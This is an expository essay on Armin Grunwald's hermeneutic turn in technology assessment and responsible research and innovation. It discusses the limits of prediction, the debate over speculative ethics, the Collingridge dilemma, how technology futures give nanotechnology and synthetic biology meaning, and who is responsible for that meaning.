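# Armin Grunwald's hermeneutic turn in technology assessment and responsible research and innovation

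## Technology assessment and the limits of prediction

Technology assessment (TA) studies the possible consequences of technology in order to advise parliaments, the public and engineers. Armin Grunwald, a German physicist and philosopher, has worked in the field since 1991. He heads Germany's largest TA institute, the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe, and since 2002 has also headed the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), which advises the national parliament. He is due to retire in 2027. *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology?* (Grunwald and Frigo, 2026) is a long written interview about his career, conducted by Giovanni Frigo, an ethicist at ITAS. Grunwald took a doctorate in physics, wrote software for airport luggage handling, and studied philosophy as a counterweight. He first heard of TA at 30, when his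 local newspaper reported the founding of TAB.

Grunwald has argued for a hermeneutic turn in TA. Hermeneutics is the study of understanding and interpretation, originally of texts and later of human expression in general. When nobody can know what a new technology will do, he proposes that assessors study the stories people tell about its future as evidence of what the technology means to people today, who gave it that meaning and with what effect.

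In *Shaping the present by creating and reflecting futures*, Grunwald dates the beginning of technology assessment to 1972, when the US Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment. Drawing on the philosopher Hans Jonas, he notes that many of the harms that worried people came from technology that worked as its makers intended. Asbestos, for example, served its purpose, but the damage to people's health appeared decades later. Technology assessment grew out of the need to anticipate such harms, because trial and error was too slow to deal with them.

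TA has since developed three branches. In policy advice, assessors work for parliaments and ministries; TAB, for instance, gives the Bundestag options and leaves the choice to its members. In public dialogue, citizens and stakeholders take part in the assessment. In engineering, assessors work alongside the people who design the technology. Responsible research and innovation (RRI), which Grunwald calls "a more recent member of the big TA family", has been prominent in Europe since about 2010 and brings ethics and public involvement into innovation itself.

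### Where the standard method broke

The standard method of technology assessment is consequentialist, and the field's German name, *Technikfolgenabschätzung*, contains the word for consequences (*Folgen*). An assessor starts from a present decision, such as whether to fund or regulate a technology, and works out what the technology might bring about. The assessor then evaluates whether those consequences would be desirable, acceptable or responsible, and uses that evaluation to advise on the decision. Grunwald draws this as a loop that starts in the present, passes through some possible futures and returns to the present.

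Technology assessment depends on projecting consequences, because without projections it has nothing to evaluate. In the early years, practitioners expected to predict technologies and their effects so that society could adapt. From the 1980s, they stopped believing that technology follows a fixed course and tried to influence its development, but that also requires some idea of which design leads to which result.

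Around 2000, members of parliament in Britain and Germany, and several ministries, wanted advice on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, but projections of its consequences failed. Nanotechnology was a typical case of new and emerging science and technology (NEST), the label for fields so young that people know little about their uses or effects. An environmental impact assessment, which authorities require before they approve a power plant, needs data solid enough to survive a challenge in court. Almost no such data existed for nanotechnology, and nobody knew which products would come. Classical risk assessment was impossible for the same reason. Grunwald recalls that in this debate the established approach to technology assessment (TA), which he calls "TA consequentialism", "simply did not work".

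The gap has since closed, and assessors can now study nanoproducts with ordinary methods, but this came too late for the politicians who had asked two decades earlier. Grunwald generalises the point in *Assigning meaning to NEST by technology futures* (2017), where he writes that people in such fields argue over interpretations, associations and speculations that no one has a strategy for proving objectively.

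### Three ways of drawing orientation from the future

In 2013 Grunwald set out three ways in which statements about the future can guide a decision, and he tied each to a condition.

Prediction works where causal or statistical knowledge is good enough for forecasts to agree. Decision-makers can then treat the forecast as fixed and look for the option that fits it best. Politicians and journalists often hope for this, but Grunwald thinks it seldom succeeds on complex social questions, partly because people react to forecasts, so publishing one changes the situation it describes. He also considers the approach logically flawed, because asking for the best decision assumes that part of the future depends on the choice while another part does not. If the forecast determines the choice, nothing is left to decide and an algorithm could replace the decision-maker. He draws a comparison with weather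 forecasts, which are reliable in stable conditions, when few people need them.

Unlike predictions, scenarios can work when projections differ, as long as there are good arguments for a corridor of plausible developments and against whatever lies outside it. A government can then look for a "robust" strategy, one expected to do well in every scenario within the corridor. In Grunwald's example, projections of energy demand for 2050 differed by factors of two to four, but analysts could set aside the extreme ones as implausible.

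Hermeneutic reading is for cases where assessors cannot narrow the possible futures to a plausible range. Early visions of nanotechnology and human enhancement ranged from near-paradise to apocalypse, and nobody had the knowledge to rank them. Because contradictory premises support any conclusion, each party can pick the future that suits it and use it to justify what it already wanted. Assessors can still analyse the visions, show what went into them and ask why people argue about them as they do. The aim is only to make democratic debate more open and better informed, not to identify a "right" decision.

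Grunwald concedes that agreement among projections comes in degrees, so the boundaries here are not sharp and someone has to judge how much agreement is enough. That judgement matters a lot because an assessor who finds no plausible corridor also gives up on finding a robust strategy.

Contradictory stories about the future can still inform, because they reflect the hopes, fears and assumptions of the people who tell them. Grunwald borrows a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. A *future present* is the world as it will actually be at some later date, and *present futures* are the images of that world that people hold now. Researchers can study only present futures, which people build out of current knowledge, estimates, values, the assumption that most things will go on as before, and sometimes plain invention. Suppose two writers start from the same laboratory results, and one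 foresees the end of scarcity while the other foresees ruin. The difference must come from what each writer added to the results, such as a hope, a fear or a view of how societies handle new tools. The less shared knowledge there is, the more an image of the future depends on what its maker adds.

In 2015 Grunwald went further, writing that where neither predictions nor scenarios succeed, images of the future reveal "exclusively something about us in the present" (as translated in *Present futures from Grunwald*, a master's thesis chapter). "Exclusively" is too strong, because one of the rival images may turn out to be right. The defensible claim is that nobody can yet tell which one will.

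### The dispute over speculation

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at Darmstadt, questioned whether ethicists should spend time on such visions at all. In *If and Then* (2007), he criticized a pattern of reasoning that he found throughout the debate on nanotechnology and human enhancement. A sentence begins with an "if" about a possible technical development and ends with a consequence that demands attention now. By the end of the sentence, a development that looked improbable at the start appears inevitable. Nordmann called this foreshortening the conditional.

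His clearest example is life extension. One can legitimately say that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. When this conditional is foreshortened, it becomes the charge that anyone who doubts that research can deliver immortality in good time is complicit in murder, which turns a remote possibility into a duty to support the research.

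Nordmann thought that foresight built on credulity should not be taken seriously, and that many of the questions it prompts are unintelligible. He also argued that ethical concern is a scarce resource, and that ethicists who waste it on incredible futures neglect the changes already under way. He did not object to conditionals as such. He accepted the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if current warming trends continue, because it leads people to ask whether the trends will continue and whether anyone can stop them.

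In 2008 Rebecca Roache, also a philosopher, answered the argument that speculation takes attention from more urgent issues. She argued that a ban on speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. In her view, ethicists should focus on how much of value is at stake, and an unlikely outcome can be worth preparing for if it is bad enough. Cost-benefit analysis follows the same logic. It multiplies the size of a loss by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths counts as much as the certain death of a thousand people.

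Roache set aside Nordmann's other complaints, including that this kind of talk makes speculative scenarios look more likely than they are. The two positions therefore conflict less than they seem to, because an ethicist can study an improbable outcome and still call it improbable. The more serious problem for her reply is that the multiplication needs at least a rough probability, and nobody had one for many of the early visions of nanotechnology.

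Grunwald takes something from each of them. He holds that speculation has a place in reflection on future technology, provided that somebody clarifies its standing as knowledge, but that such reflection never counts as applied ethics. He classes it as "explorative philosophy", which includes hermeneutics, anthropology and the theory of knowledge. While Roache keeps speculation because the outcome might occur, his main reason is that a vision has effects in the meantime, whether or not anything comes of it. He cites the fast breeder reactor at Kalkar in Germany. The promise of almost limitless nuclear energy led to a plant that cost about seven billion Deutsche Mark, fuelled social conflict and never produced any electricity. An assessor who dismissed the promise as unrealistic would have missed these effects.

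Nordmann is closer to this approach than the tone of his critique suggests. His alternatives to speculative ethics include studying hype, the promises that researchers make, and the visions that funding calls promote. According to *From Nano to Quantum*, he and Arie Rip later asked for a "reality check" on such promises before any ethical discussion begins. The approaches still differ in purpose, since a reality check separates credible promises from implausible ones, while a hermeneutic reading studies both.

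### The Collingridge dilemma

This dispute reflects an older problem about timing, which David Collingridge described in 1980 as a dilemma of control. Early in a technology's development, people can still steer it easily, but they don't reliably know where each option leads. Later they know, but so much money and effort has gone into one path that changing it is no longer feasible. Ethicists face a similar choice between getting involved early, when they have to speculate, and getting involved late, when they have to repair problems that have already arisen.

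Grunwald first argued in 2010, and repeated to Frigo in 2026, that the dilemma rests on a false dichotomy. Taken strictly, it would make TA impossible, yet people still do TA. In practice, assessors always work somewhere between "too early" and "too late", with some knowledge and some room for change, and their task is to fit the method to the knowledge available.

Early in a technology's development, when consequentialist assessment usually fails, assessors do hermeneutic work. They clarify terms, ask what is really new and identify what is at stake, which prepares for a later assessment of the technology. In the middle period, fields of application emerge and people can imagine the first products, so assessors can build scenarios and advise on the conditions that policy should set. Late in development, when engineers are discussing roadmaps and particular designs, assessors mainly use design-oriented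 methods. These include constructive TA, which brings social concerns into the development process, and value-sensitive design, which tries to build ethical values into the product.

Grunwald holds that the more speculative a technology's consequences are, the less they can guide a concrete decision. When the question is whether to allow nanoparticles that keep food fresh for longer, TA can offer specific options for regulation, labelling and consumer protection. Early thinking about synthetic biology or human enhancement improves people's concepts, but a government should not expect more from it. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* similarly argues for matching ethical approaches to a technology's maturity.

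This sequence resolves less of the dilemma than Grunwald suggests. He grants that one of its two branches "fully applies" at the earliest stage. The sequence adds useful work to do while knowledge is missing, and the claim that there is a middle period when some knowledge has arrived and changing course is still practical. That period must last long enough for someone to act on the knowledge.

Grunwald worries that innovation may outpace technology assessment. Digitalisation and global competition shorten innovation cycles, which innovation policymakers usually welcome. Assessors, however, need time to analyse, weigh alternatives and let people deliberate. If technology develops too fast for this, assessment will always come too late and the Collingridge dilemma will return in full. He calls this a dystopian view and does not predict it, but he wants assessors to watch the pace of innovation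 as closely as its content.

### How the idea developed

Grunwald says he needed a long time to see what the hermeneutic extension involved. He traces it to the nanotechnology debate and to an earlier debate on climate change, "trapped between prediction and precaution" some thirty years ago. A 1994 article already dealt with the problem of prognosis in technology assessment. Vision assessment, the analysis of far-reaching visions of technology, came later. He dates his work on it from around 2005, although his own list of *Publications* (2024) includes *Vision Assessment*, a volume from 2000 that he edited with John Grin.

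In 2012 Grunwald published a book on technology futures, which are stories, scenarios or images that join a projected technology to a projected society. He set out the three modes of orientation in 2013. His article "The hermeneutic side of responsible research and innovation" appeared in 2014, and the 2016 book of the same title is his fullest account of the approach. In 2023 he, Nordmann and Martin Sand published a volume on hermeneutics and technology.

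Mehnert and Grunwald (2024), in *Hermeneutic technology assessment*, call the approach "a correction and extension" of consequentialist TA. An extension alone would leave the old method unchanged wherever there are data to support it, but a correction applies to those cases too. This is because the consequentialist loop takes place entirely in the present, and even a well-founded forecast is an image that somebody made at a particular time and for a purpose.

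## How new technologies acquire meaning, and how to analyse it

Most laboratory results, such as a new physical effect or a stronger polymer, attract little debate outside their field. Grunwald's central claim in *The Hermeneutic Side of Responsible Research and Innovation* (2016) is that such a result starts a public debate only once somebody ties it to a society that people hope for or fear. This link gives the technology what he calls meaning, by which he means ethical, cultural, economic, social or political relevance. In the opening chapter, *What Makes New Science and Technology Meaningful to Society?*, he adds that the public has to take part in producing this meaning alongside scientists and engineers.

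Put so broadly, the claim is close to a truism, since people seldom argue in public about things they think will not affect them. Grunwald makes a more interesting point about the order of events in *Assigning meaning to NEST by technology futures*. Assessors often say they must recognise a technology's benefits and risks as early as possible. He replies that this assumes somebody has already settled what counts as a benefit or a risk, and he wants to know how that happened.

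### Stories and definitions

New technologies get their meaning mainly from technology futures. Grunwald's example is human enhancement, the use of technology to raise the abilities of healthy people. In one story, enhancement offsets physical and mental inequalities and makes society fairer. In another, people use it to compete for influential positions, which creates a class of super-humans. Both stories can start from the same drug or implant, but they raise different concerns. People who have heard the first will worry that the poor won't get the treatment, while those who have heard the second may worry about the effects of a treatment that works.

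People also told competing stories about synthetic biology, the design of organisms with new functions. The geneticist Craig Venter presented it as an answer to the world's energy problem, while others saw it as scientists playing God by creating artificial life.

Meaning also comes from how people define and characterise a field. A definition determines which research belongs to the field, and so which hopes and fears people attach to that research, even though it looks more neutral than a story. Grunwald devotes a chapter of his 2016 book to definitions.

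### From a first stimulus to real effects

Grunwald models how a new technology acquires meaning as a hermeneutic circle. It begins with a stimulus, the first idea that connects ongoing research with a technology future, which may come in a lecture or a book. Others take up the proposed meaning, dispute it, add to it or replace parts of it, and each response gives the next speaker something new to answer. Eventually the debate has practical effects. A government may fund the research, and investors and scientists may follow, or the public may turn against the technology and legislators may restrict it.

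In the study of texts, the hermeneutic circle describes how a reader understands each passage through the whole and the whole through its passages. Grunwald draws on the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, for whom understanding is a repeated process that takes place in language and in conversation with others. People who discuss a technology may come to agree on what it means, and so understand it in a new way. This agreement lasts only until somebody challenges it. The process never returns to its starting point, so Grunwald describes it as a spiral of change and learning. In the extreme cases, a story about the future either comes true because people act on it or provokes so much resistance that it does not.

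Grunwald gives the stimulus more weight than any later turn of the circle. Because it comes at the start of the debate, it can shape which applications people discuss, which distinctions they draw and what they see as an opportunity or a risk. Later speakers have to start from it even when they disagree, and he argues that they can change it only gradually. The process can also reinforce itself, as when a promising story attracts some research funding and then much larger investments. Assessors have been moving "upstream" for years, from finished products towards the origins of a debate, and Grunwald holds that they can go no further than the stimulus.

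Yet Grunwald also allows that later debate may turn a technology's first meaning into its opposite. This is hard to reconcile with gradual change, as his main case, nanotechnology, shows.

### Nanotechnology and climate engineering

Grunwald names two candidates for the stimulus in nanotechnology. One is the physicist Richard Feynman's talk to the American Physical Society in December 1959 about manipulating matter at the scale of atoms. The other is the engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. According to the philosopher Martin Sand, in *On "not having a future"* (2019), Drexler's campaigning set off the public debate, the press coverage and much research under the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, although people usually trace the idea to Feynman.

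In *Understanding Nanotechnology*, a chapter of the 2016 book, Grunwald recalls that the public had few worries about nanotechnology in the 1990s, when people often used the prefix "nano" as a synonym for good science. Researchers promised materials with finely tuned properties and innovations in almost every industry. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy published an essay in *Wired* on why the future might not need human beings. He warned of nanobots, of people losing control over technology, and of "grey goo", which is what would remain if self-copying machines consumed everything around them. A period of fear followed before the debate calmed down. People now treat nanotechnology as a branch of materials research, a change Grunwald calls normalisation.

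People also disagreed about what nanotechnology was. Grunwald argues that disputes over definitions, as well as disputes over futures, helped society come to terms with it. Sand notes that the word was an elastic umbrella term, which made it useful to journalists and left plenty of room for imagination. The definition people use affects the questions they ask. If nanotechnology means machines that build things atom by atom, people will ask about grey goo. They will ask whether a coating or a powder is toxic, which a laboratory can test, if it means any material with structures a few billionths of a metre across. The shift in concern from runaway machines to toxicity was probably a large part of normalisation.

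The nanotechnology case fits the circle well, but it gives less support to the claim about the stimulus. Joy turned Drexler's hope into fear but kept his picture of tiny self-copying machines, whose dangers Drexler had already raised, so the first framing survived at that stage. Normalisation then removed the picture too. The stimulus now survives mainly through its real effects, such as research programmes, new journals and the practice of vision assessment.

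Climate engineering, deliberate intervention in the climate to counter global warming, began with a social problem, whereas nanotechnology began with a technical prospect and people then asked what it might mean for society. Grunwald (2016), in *Technology to Combat Climate Change*, calls the case very different from the others in the book, and he discusses the limits of earlier solutions before he turns to climate engineering as a technical option. Like the other cases, it depends on very distant technology futures, which he also reads hermeneutically. The contrast suggests that a technology does not always need a visionary to make it matter. A device that removes carbon dioxide from the air has a public meaning as soon as somebody proposes it, although people can still dispute whether it is a remedy or an excuse to keep emitting.

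### Reading a technology future

In *Assigning meaning to NEST by technology futures*, Grunwald wants the analyst to ask first which people and organisations were behind a technology future, what motivated them, and which networks or pressure groups they belonged to. The analyst then works out what they wanted to achieve and which values, interests and views of society's problems went into the result. Diagrams, artworks and films count as evidence alongside texts, and he suggests studying the wave of films about synthetic biology. He calls the whole set of actors, objects and conditions that drives a circle the "hermeneutic constellation".

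The methods vary with the question. Discourse analysis can trace how statements spread through a network of actors, observation in laboratories can show how researchers construct a future, and philosophers of science can trace the history of that future's concepts. In *The Futures Circle*, Mehnert (2024) finds that this gives analysts too little guidance. An earlier list of questions by Grunwald ranges from a vision's hidden premises to what it "tells us about us today", and such questions overwhelm an analyst who tries to answer them all at once.

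Mehnert's remedy comes from the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur. In *Time and Narrative*, Ricoeur argued that interpreters should examine the world a story's author drew on (*prefiguration*) and what readers do with the story (*refiguration*), as well as how its plot is composed (*configuration*). Mehnert makes each of the three a step in the analysis.

Prefiguration covers what a vision's authors already took for granted. Visions of human enhancement, for example, tend to presuppose that a human being is an upgradable machine, which is only one of many ideas of what a human being is. Governments also differ in what they take for granted. Mehnert cites a comparison by Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who found that the US government saw itself as a responsible regulator containing the risks of nuclear power, while the South Korean government saw the same technology as a step in building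 the nation's economy and military. The analyst also asks what the authors left out.

Configuration is the making of the vision in a particular medium and genre. A writer can say that everyone will be happy in the future, but a film director has to show what that happiness looks like. Science fiction needs conflict, so technology is often the villain. Some plots recur across technologies, such as the opening of Pandora's box, which researchers found in the debate on nanotechnology. Single words matter too. Nordmann pointed out that the term "emerging technology" suggests a rising tide, so people ask when the technology will arrive and forget to ask whether it will.

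Refiguration covers what happens once a vision reaches its audience. A public vision assigns people roles, as a script does, and anyone who dislikes their role has to object openly. It can also coordinate people who do not trust each other. For example, chipmakers made Moore's law, the prediction that the computing power of a chip doubles about every two years, come true by acting on it. Each suspected that the others would act on it, and none wanted to fall behind.

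This last step leads back to the first, because a vision that people accept becomes part of what later authors take for granted. Mehnert shows this with mind uploading, the idea of copying a person's mind to a computer. The idea draws on an old wish for immortality, and science fiction has made it familiar since the 1980s. This background made it possible for the company Nectome to announce a plan to scan a living person's brain, which would have killed the person, and later revive the mind on a computer. Nectome soon withdrew its claims. Mehnert argues that such visions also change the concept of mind, so that "mind" comes to mean whatever instruments can measure.

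Grunwald's circle models how a debate develops over years, while Mehnert's orders the steps in an analyst's work on a vision. *The Questions of Hermeneutic TA* (Sand, 2023) works towards a toolbox of questions. The chapter appears in *Hermeneutics, History, and Technology* (Grunwald, Nordmann and Sand, 2023), which extends the hermeneutic approach from stories to prototypes and models. Two questions from Sand's 2019 article belong in any such toolbox: why do some futures gain traction when others do not, and how much of their success comes from the social standing of their promoters?

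### How much the first stimulus explains

Grunwald's claim about the stimulus rests on histories that scholars reconstructed afterwards, not on measurements of how people understood a technology at the start and how that understanding changed. He acknowledges that the circle needs empirical investigation and that researchers do not yet understand the "biographies" of meanings well. He proposes pooling the many case studies already published.

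The material would still be biased after pooling. A historian who starts from a large debate and works backwards will nearly always find an early text that resembles it. Nanotechnology has two such texts, 27 years apart, and Grunwald does not choose between them. Lectures and books whose ideas nobody took up rarely appear in these histories. To show that the first framing has special power, researchers would have to follow a set of visions from their beginnings, including those that failed, and see whether early ones last longer than later ones.

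The Futures Circle raises another difficulty. If every vision draws on what its authors' culture already takes for granted, the meaning does not originate with the stimulus, and an analyst can trace it back further than Grunwald thinks. Drexler's readers, for example, may already have been receptive to a book like his.

Sand offers a rival explanation of why some early visions were so influential. Drexler and the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who promoted space colonies, both had technical expertise, found wealthy supporters and set up non-profit institutes to spread their ideas. Drawing on the historian Patrick McCray, Sand suggests that the promoter's standing may matter more than the vision's content. It may also matter more than being first. Grunwald's examples cannot show whether standing or timing mattered more, because the people who spoke early also knew how to attract attention.

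### Whose visions assessors study

Sand mainly objects to assessors' choice of which visions to study. In his view, they have given most of their attention to the visions of a small group of highly educated, well-off men from the Northern Hemisphere, and this attention has made those visions more important. He recalls the first "Space Day", in August 1977, when about a thousand enthusiasts gathered in a Los Angeles museum to hear O'Neill. Outside, laid-off workers carried signs that read "Jobs on Earth, Not in Space". Sand sees a similar pattern in synthetic biology. According to the campaign organisation ETC Group, the organisers of a 2006 meeting of leading scientists in Berkeley turned away civil society representatives for lack of space.

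One might say that the people outside these meetings did not have a future. Sand distinguishes five things this could mean:

- They will not live long.
- They lack the education to anticipate what a technology could do.
- They have lost hope that their wishes will come true.
- They have no comprehensive vision of a technological society.
- They have a vision but no voice in decisions.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Training in foresight helps people who want to form a vision but lack the knowledge to do so. It doesn't help people whom decision-makers ignore, and it may impose a high-tech way of thinking on people who care more about something else. The workers in Los Angeles did have an idea of the future, in which employment mattered more than space travel.

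Futures of this plain kind can change what happens to a technology. Up to 100,000 people joined the protests against Stuttgart 21, a plan to rebuild the city's main railway station, and the 300 trees due to be cut down became a symbol of the damage. The protesters did not need a rival vision of rail transport to unseat the conservative government, which lost power to the Greens, or to win a referendum, although the project went ahead.

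Sand's objection calls for a change in Grunwald's method. Grunwald asks who wrote a vision, for what purpose and in which medium, and these questions apply only to visions that somebody has published. An assessor who starts from published visions will not find the wish for a job among them, and has to ask people directly. Sand does not conclude that assessors should collect everyone's vision of the future. No institution could do that, and a longer list would make the choice harder. He also accepts that some people would rather leave the future to experts.

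### Judging an interpretation

Later events can show that a forecast was wrong, but they can't settle a disagreement between interpretations. One analyst may read Drexler's book as a wish to escape scarcity, for example, and another as a bid for research money.

In his 2026 interview with Frigo, Grunwald sets out quality standards for TA in general and holds that hermeneutic knowledge needs rational checking like any other knowledge. He says assessors should present their results as chains of "if" and "then" and disclose every "if". The quality of a result depends on whether the "then" follows, while democratic politics should decide whether to adopt the "if". Nordmann criticised this same form of sentence for turning a remote possibility into a present demand, and Grunwald's rule guards against that by keeping the condition explicit.

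Following the philosopher Helen Longino, he also wants assessors to open their results to mutual criticism. Scientists can point out conflicts with established knowledge. Organised stakeholders can test a result against their own knowledge, values and interests, and citizens without a direct stake can question it from outside.

These standards work well for much of what an interpreter claims. The analyst who reads *Engines of Creation* as a bid for money would have to state the premises, for instance that Drexler was already looking for donors when he wrote it. A historian could check that, and Drexler could object. The standards are weaker for a reading such as Mehnert's, that mind uploading expresses a wish for immortality. Critics can ask for the premises and propose another reading. But two analysts may both argue openly and validly and still disagree, and Grunwald gives no rule for choosing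 between them. Criticism also exposes a shared assumption only if some critics do not share it, so critics from the same circles as the visionaries may miss what Sand noticed.

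## Responsibility for meaning and the link with responsible research and innovation

An interpreter who has worked out who wrote a vision, and why, can go on to ask whether its author acted responsibly. Discussions of responsibility in research usually concern what a technology may do to people years from now. In *Assigning meaning to NEST by technology futures*, Grunwald argues that people are also responsible for the meaning they give a technology today. His argument has four steps:

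1. Giving a technology meaning is an action. Technology futures do not arise on their own, because somebody has to construct them.
2. The authors of a technology future have purposes, and want to achieve something by spreading it.
3. They need means to do so, such as texts, diagrams, works of art or films.
4. Using these means is an intervention in the real world. It can change a public debate or a funding decision, whether or not the author intended this.

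People are responsible for their actions, so anyone who creates a technology future is responsible for it. According to Grunwald, this holds whether or not that future is likely. Joy's essay on grey goo, for example, frightened readers although nobody had built a self-copying machine.

The argument remains consequentialist, as Grunwald himself says. He takes his idea of responsibility from the sociologist Max Weber, who contrasted people who act on principle whatever happens with people who answer for the results. Answering for results requires knowledge of them, or at least a plausible picture. Nobody had either for the distant effects of early nanotechnology, so judgments about those effects would have been arbitrary. A story's effects on a debate come sooner, and researchers can observe many of them, so Grunwald applies the consequentialist reasoning to these effects instead.

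Grunwald adds responsibility for meaning to the older responsibility for consequences. A company that promotes a new pesticide as the end of hunger would have to answer for that promise as well as for the pesticide's effects on groundwater.

Grunwald suggests that changing the object of assessment eases the Collingridge dilemma between early control and late knowledge, but he also asks whether the difficulty has merely moved. To some extent it has, because an author decides whether to publish a vision before knowing how readers will respond, and can't withdraw it once they have.

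### Whether plausibility matters

Grunwald's claim that plausibility makes no difference is harder to accept. Suppose a warning about nanobots leads a government to stop funding a branch of nanotechnology. The warning has served the public if nanobots are a real danger, but has deprived it of some useful research if they are impossible. The present effect is the same in both cases, and nobody can say whether it is good without some view of how plausible the danger is.

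Judging the author's conduct raises the same problem. One writer may derive a danger from careful calculations while another invents it to sell books. They may cause equal alarm, but most people would blame only the second. Grunwald cites D. S. Horner, who holds forecasters accountable for their forecasts as people are for their promises. This comparison works against Grunwald, because it is irresponsible to make a promise without any reason to think one can keep it.

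The four steps do show that authors owe an account of their stories, even unlikely ones. How good the account is depends partly on what the author had reason to believe. This standard still works when nobody can estimate a probability, because the author can say so. Readers can check today whether the author presented a speculation as such or as a forecast.

Grunwald acknowledges that his distinction may be hard to understand. He asks whether it makes sense to discuss such stories without assumptions about their plausibility, and leaves the question to further research.

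### Authors who cannot foresee the effects

It is also unclear how far an author's responsibility extends. When Drexler raised the dangers of self-copying machines, he could not have known that Joy would revive them 14 years later. Each new speaker in the hermeneutic circle can change a technology's meaning in ways the first author does not foresee or control. Grunwald replies that people can be responsible under uncertainty too, and points to a proposal by Martin Sand that draws on virtue ethics, which judges people more by character traits, such as honesty or care, than by the results of their actions.

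Sand examines the responsibility of "visioneers", McCray's name for scientists and engineers who develop and promote a sweeping vision of future technology. *The Virtues and Vices of Innovators* (Sand, 2018) starts from the fact that innovators do not control large parts of the process and do not know its possible consequences in advance. His book *Futures, Visions and Responsibility* (2018) covers intention and freedom as preconditions of responsibility, and the problem of moral luck. If two visionaries write with equal care, but the public ignores one book and panics over the other, people will blame only the second author for what was a matter of chance, whereas a judgement of character would treat both alike.

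*Virtue Ethics for Responsible Innovation* (Steen, Sand and Van de Poel, 2021) considers innovators in general. People associate responsibility with care and caution, and innovation with risk-taking and speed, so the two seem incompatible. Steen, Sand and Van de Poel argue that virtue ethics can help because it focuses on the people who innovate. They treat practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a situation calls for, as the key virtue.

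The proposal suits Grunwald's problem, since others can judge an author's honesty as soon as the vision appears. It also changes his argument, which held authors responsible because their stories have effects. A virtue ethicist can criticise a careless vision even if nobody read it. The proposal also makes plausibility matter again, because an honest author cares whether a vision could come true. However, many visions come from ministries, companies and film studios, and it is harder to ascribe a character to an organisation than to an individual such as Drexler.

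### Four roles for the assessor

Technology assessors routinely handle technology futures, so the argument applies to them too. TAB's studies for the Bundestag consider what fields such as nanotechnology, brain research, synthetic biology and human enhancement mean for society. Grunwald distinguishes four roles an assessor can take towards a technology future: producer, user, critic and observer. Venter's promise that synthetic biology would solve the world's energy problem shows how much these roles differ, though Grunwald does not apply them to it.

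An assessor acting as a producer builds new futures. For synthetic biology, this would mean working out how much fuel engineered organisms could supply, at what cost and with what side effects. Grunwald thinks assessors do this mainly in mature fields such as energy supply, and seldom in young ones.

A user bases an assessment on a future that somebody else, such as a think tank, has put forward. An assessor who used Venter's promise to advise on energy policy would have to look for the values and interests hidden in it. For example, the promise directs attention to new sources of energy and away from using less energy.

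A critic questions the meaning someone has given a technology and offers alternatives. The critic might counter Venter's promise with the charge that scientists are playing God, or with a future in which fuel crops for the new organisms compete with food. Sometimes civil society organisations supply these alternatives, and sometimes assessors have to. Grunwald suspects that the critic's role is the most important one in young fields.

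An assessor who acts as an observer reports on the debate from outside. They would study how journalists, investors and members of parliament took up Venter's promise, without judging it.

Grunwald says the roles bring different forms of accountability, but he doesn't work these out. A producer would presumably answer for the scenario itself, and a user for any premise they accepted without examining it. Even the observer, whose position looks the safest, takes part in giving the technology meaning, because a report to parliament on Venter's promise also makes the promise more prominent.

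### The critic and the honest broker

Grunwald's commitment to criticism is in tension with his view that assessors should act as "honest brokers", Roger Pielke's term for advisers who set out the alternatives and leave the choice to others. TAB is his main example, and in the interview with Frigo he contrasts it with academies of science, which often tell politicians what to do. The party groups on the supervising committee must agree on TAB's topics and on approving its results. Between these two decisions, the researchers work independently, as their contract guarantees.

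Yet TA also aims to "make a difference", and Grunwald admits that this seems inconsistent with keeping a distance. He answers that an honest broker has influence anyway. Choosing a topic can have effects, and TAB's study of a long power blackout had an impact before TAB published the results. Adding an option changes how the existing options look and makes it harder for a politician to claim that there is no alternative. Assessors also give arguments for and against each option. All this presupposes that arguments count in politics. Grunwald believes they do, although he knows that some people find this too idealistic.

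On this account, a critic who presents an alternative to Venter's future acts as a broker. This covers criticism that widens a debate, but an assessor may also conclude that a promise is misleading and cannot express that by adding options. Grunwald values the consensus rule because it prevents socialist or conservative reports. But the rule could also make such a finding difficult to publish, because a party that had built its energy policy on Venter's promise could withhold approval. He concedes that assessors who depend on the political system may censor themselves, for instance about the goal of unlimited economic growth.

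Pierre Delvenne, a University of Liège researcher who also practises TA, argues in *Responsible research and innovation as a travesty of technology assessment?* (2017) that assessors should give up the claim to neutrality. He points out that they typically favour more participation in decisions, and that left-wing parties did much to establish TA in Europe. He wants assessors to take sides openly without becoming a research unit for any party.

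Grunwald accepts that neutrality has limits. He imagines a dictator who commissions a study of surveillance technology to make sure opponents cannot hack it. He would not call the study TA, however sound its methods, because it excludes the people affected. When populist movements try to strip minorities of civil rights, he says, assessors must defend democracy. Grunwald takes sides on who may join a debate but not on its outcome, whereas Delvenne would let assessors press for particular outcomes. TAB could hardly follow Delvenne's advice, since it needs the agreement of parties that want different things.

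Drawing on the philosophers John Dewey and Jürgen Habermas, Grunwald bases his position on deliberative democracy, the view that political decisions gain legitimacy from reasoned public discussion open to those affected. Applied to technology futures, this view means that neither scientists nor politicians alone should decide what a technology means. Citizens and stakeholders should join the discussion early, propose other meanings and share the responsibility.

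Grunwald notes in his discussion of technological risk that responsibility can become "thin" as it spreads over many people. The same could happen to responsibility for meaning. If everyone who debates synthetic biology is responsible for its meaning, it becomes harder to say what Venter in particular is responsible for.

### How TA and RRI are related

Shared responsibility is also central to RRI. In 2013 Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten proposed four dimensions for RRI: anticipation, inclusion, reflexivity and responsiveness. Grunwald's three dimensions for TA are anticipation, inclusion and complexity management (deciding what is relevant enough to consider). He treats reflexivity, the habit of examining one's own assumptions, as the purpose of all three. Responsiveness, the readiness to change course, has no direct counterpart on his list. One likely reason is that researchers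 who practise RRI can redirect their own project, while a TA adviser to parliament can only inform the people who decide.

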